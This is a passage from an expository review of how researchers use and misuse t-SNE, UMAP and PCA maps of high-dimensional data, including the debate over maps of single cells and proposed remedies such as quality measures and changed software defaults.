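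Researchers most often used the map as confirmation. In one study, they measured 41 honeys with an electronic "tongue" of chemical sensors and plotted the results with PCA. They took the separate clusters as confirmation that the sensors could be used to identify which flowers the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier instead, because it can use all the measurements. The same advice applies to a hidden layer, where training a simple classifier on some activation vectors and testing it on others directly measures how well the layer separates the classes.

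None of the 71 papers used the kind of interactive analysis tools that visual analytics researchers build. Cashman and colleagues say this is partly because standard methods are easier to reproduce. Readers of such papers therefore see a still picture, without the neighbour lists that the Embedding Projector's users found so helpful.

Neither review measures how researchers use maps of neural networks in particular. Jeon and colleagues sampled visualisation venues, and Cashman and colleagues excluded computer science.

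### The argument over maps of cells

Biologists have argued most openly about whether to use these maps at all. Chari and Pachter argued against them using a program that arranges cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant's, while trying to preserve some of the distances in the data. By their measures of distances between and within cell types, the elephant-shaped map was about as faithful to the data as the t-SNE and UMAP maps. They concluded that the shapes on the usual maps are just as arbitrary.

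Lause, Berens and Kobak repeated the comparison with different measures. They checked whether each cell kept its nearest neighbours and whether cells of the same type stayed together. The elephant-shaped map did much worse on these measures than the t-SNE and UMAP maps.

The two results are compatible because one is about distances between cells and the other is about which cells are neighbours. Chari and Pachter's test does not fully support their call to abandon the maps, because many users only want to know which cells are similar.

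The defence is harder to apply to networks. Biologists can compare the groups on a map with cell types known from other experiments, but someone who maps a hidden layer usually has only the class labels. These can't confirm a group that nobody expected, such as the two clusters for each house number.

De Bodt and colleagues defend the maps as a way to spot patterns and errors in data, such as a cluster of retracted papers on a map of abstracts, wrong labels and duplicated samples. They point out that critics rarely attack clustering programs, which arguably distort data more because they force every point into a discrete category.

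De Bodt and colleagues acknowledge that the maps can exaggerate divisions. On the t-SNE and UMAP maps of human genomes, a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. This makes the populations look more sharply divided than they are in the data, and de Bodt and colleagues warn that such pictures can fuel public controversy.

Their rule is that a flat map should never be the basis for a definitive scientific claim. Researchers can use a map to form a hypothesis, which they must then test in another way. Following this rule would remove much of the disagreement with Chari and Pachter, but many researchers in Cashman and colleagues' sample used the map itself as the test.

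Researchers also disagree about whether an exploratory map belongs in a paper. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data but warns that it easily misleads people who don't understand how it works. De Bodt and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that few readers ever download the data behind a paper. A map lets readers examine the data's structure and perhaps notice something the researchers missed. That benefit depends on readers recognising the method's errors, which Irizarry doubts they can do.

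### Proposed remedies

De Bodt and colleagues make 20 recommendations, some of which only affect how the picture looks. For t-SNE and UMAP, they advise removing the tick marks and labels such as "t-SNE 1", because the ticks encourage readers to measure distances. Both axes should have the same scale. On evidence, they advise researchers to report their software and settings, publish additional maps made with other methods or settings, and, if a map is important to their argument, state what share of neighbours it preserves. They advise against running clustering programs on the map's two coordinates.

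Jeon and colleagues propose a procedure with four steps:

1. Decide which of the seven tasks the map is for.
2. Choose a method and a quality measure that suit the task.
3. Adjust the settings to improve that measure.
4. Check where the finished map is distorted, using software that marks badly placed points.

The third step would replace tuning by eye, but it works only if the measure is sensible. For example, someone who chose settings by the map's own silhouette score would still be selecting maps with well-separated clusters.

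Researchers can also change the method. DensMAP, a version of UMAP, is designed to preserve the density of each cluster, and UMATO, which Jeon helped to develop, is designed to preserve global as well as local structure. Jeon and colleagues show that both do better than t-SNE and UMAP on a simple two-dimensional dataset, but that doesn't mean people draw better conclusions from them.

In the October 2025 version of their paper, Jeon and colleagues imagined a program, VoyagerDR, that would recommend the best method and settings for a given dataset and task. They worried that its users would never learn how the methods work. In the final version, they instead favour software that does the tedious work and warns about bad settings but leaves the final decision to the user. They have not built or tested such a program.

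More written guidance seems unlikely to help much. *Navigating High-Dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a guide to the literature on using these methods reliably, and three experts judged the guide useful. But non-experts need the most help, and two of the eight experts interviewed about misuse said that beginners struggle even with survey papers. Jeon and colleagues therefore recommend workshops and tutorials, but they give no evidence that these change what people publish.

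The best evidence for any remedy comes from the t-viSNE experiment, in which colouring the dots by their density in the original data helped most participants avoid a common mistake. This supports the fourth step of the procedure, which is to show the distortion on the map itself. The experiment tested one dataset in a single session, so it doesn't establish that researchers would keep using such displays or make fewer errors in their papers.

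Changing the software's defaults would probably reach more people than another guide. Cashman and colleagues found that most researchers left the settings at their default values. By default, a plotting program could omit the axis ticks, use equal scales and print the share of preserved neighbours. Journals could require papers to report the settings and one quality score, which would also give reviewers something to question when a map uses a popular method. A journal could test such a rule by having coders compare papers from before and after the change without knowing their publication dates.
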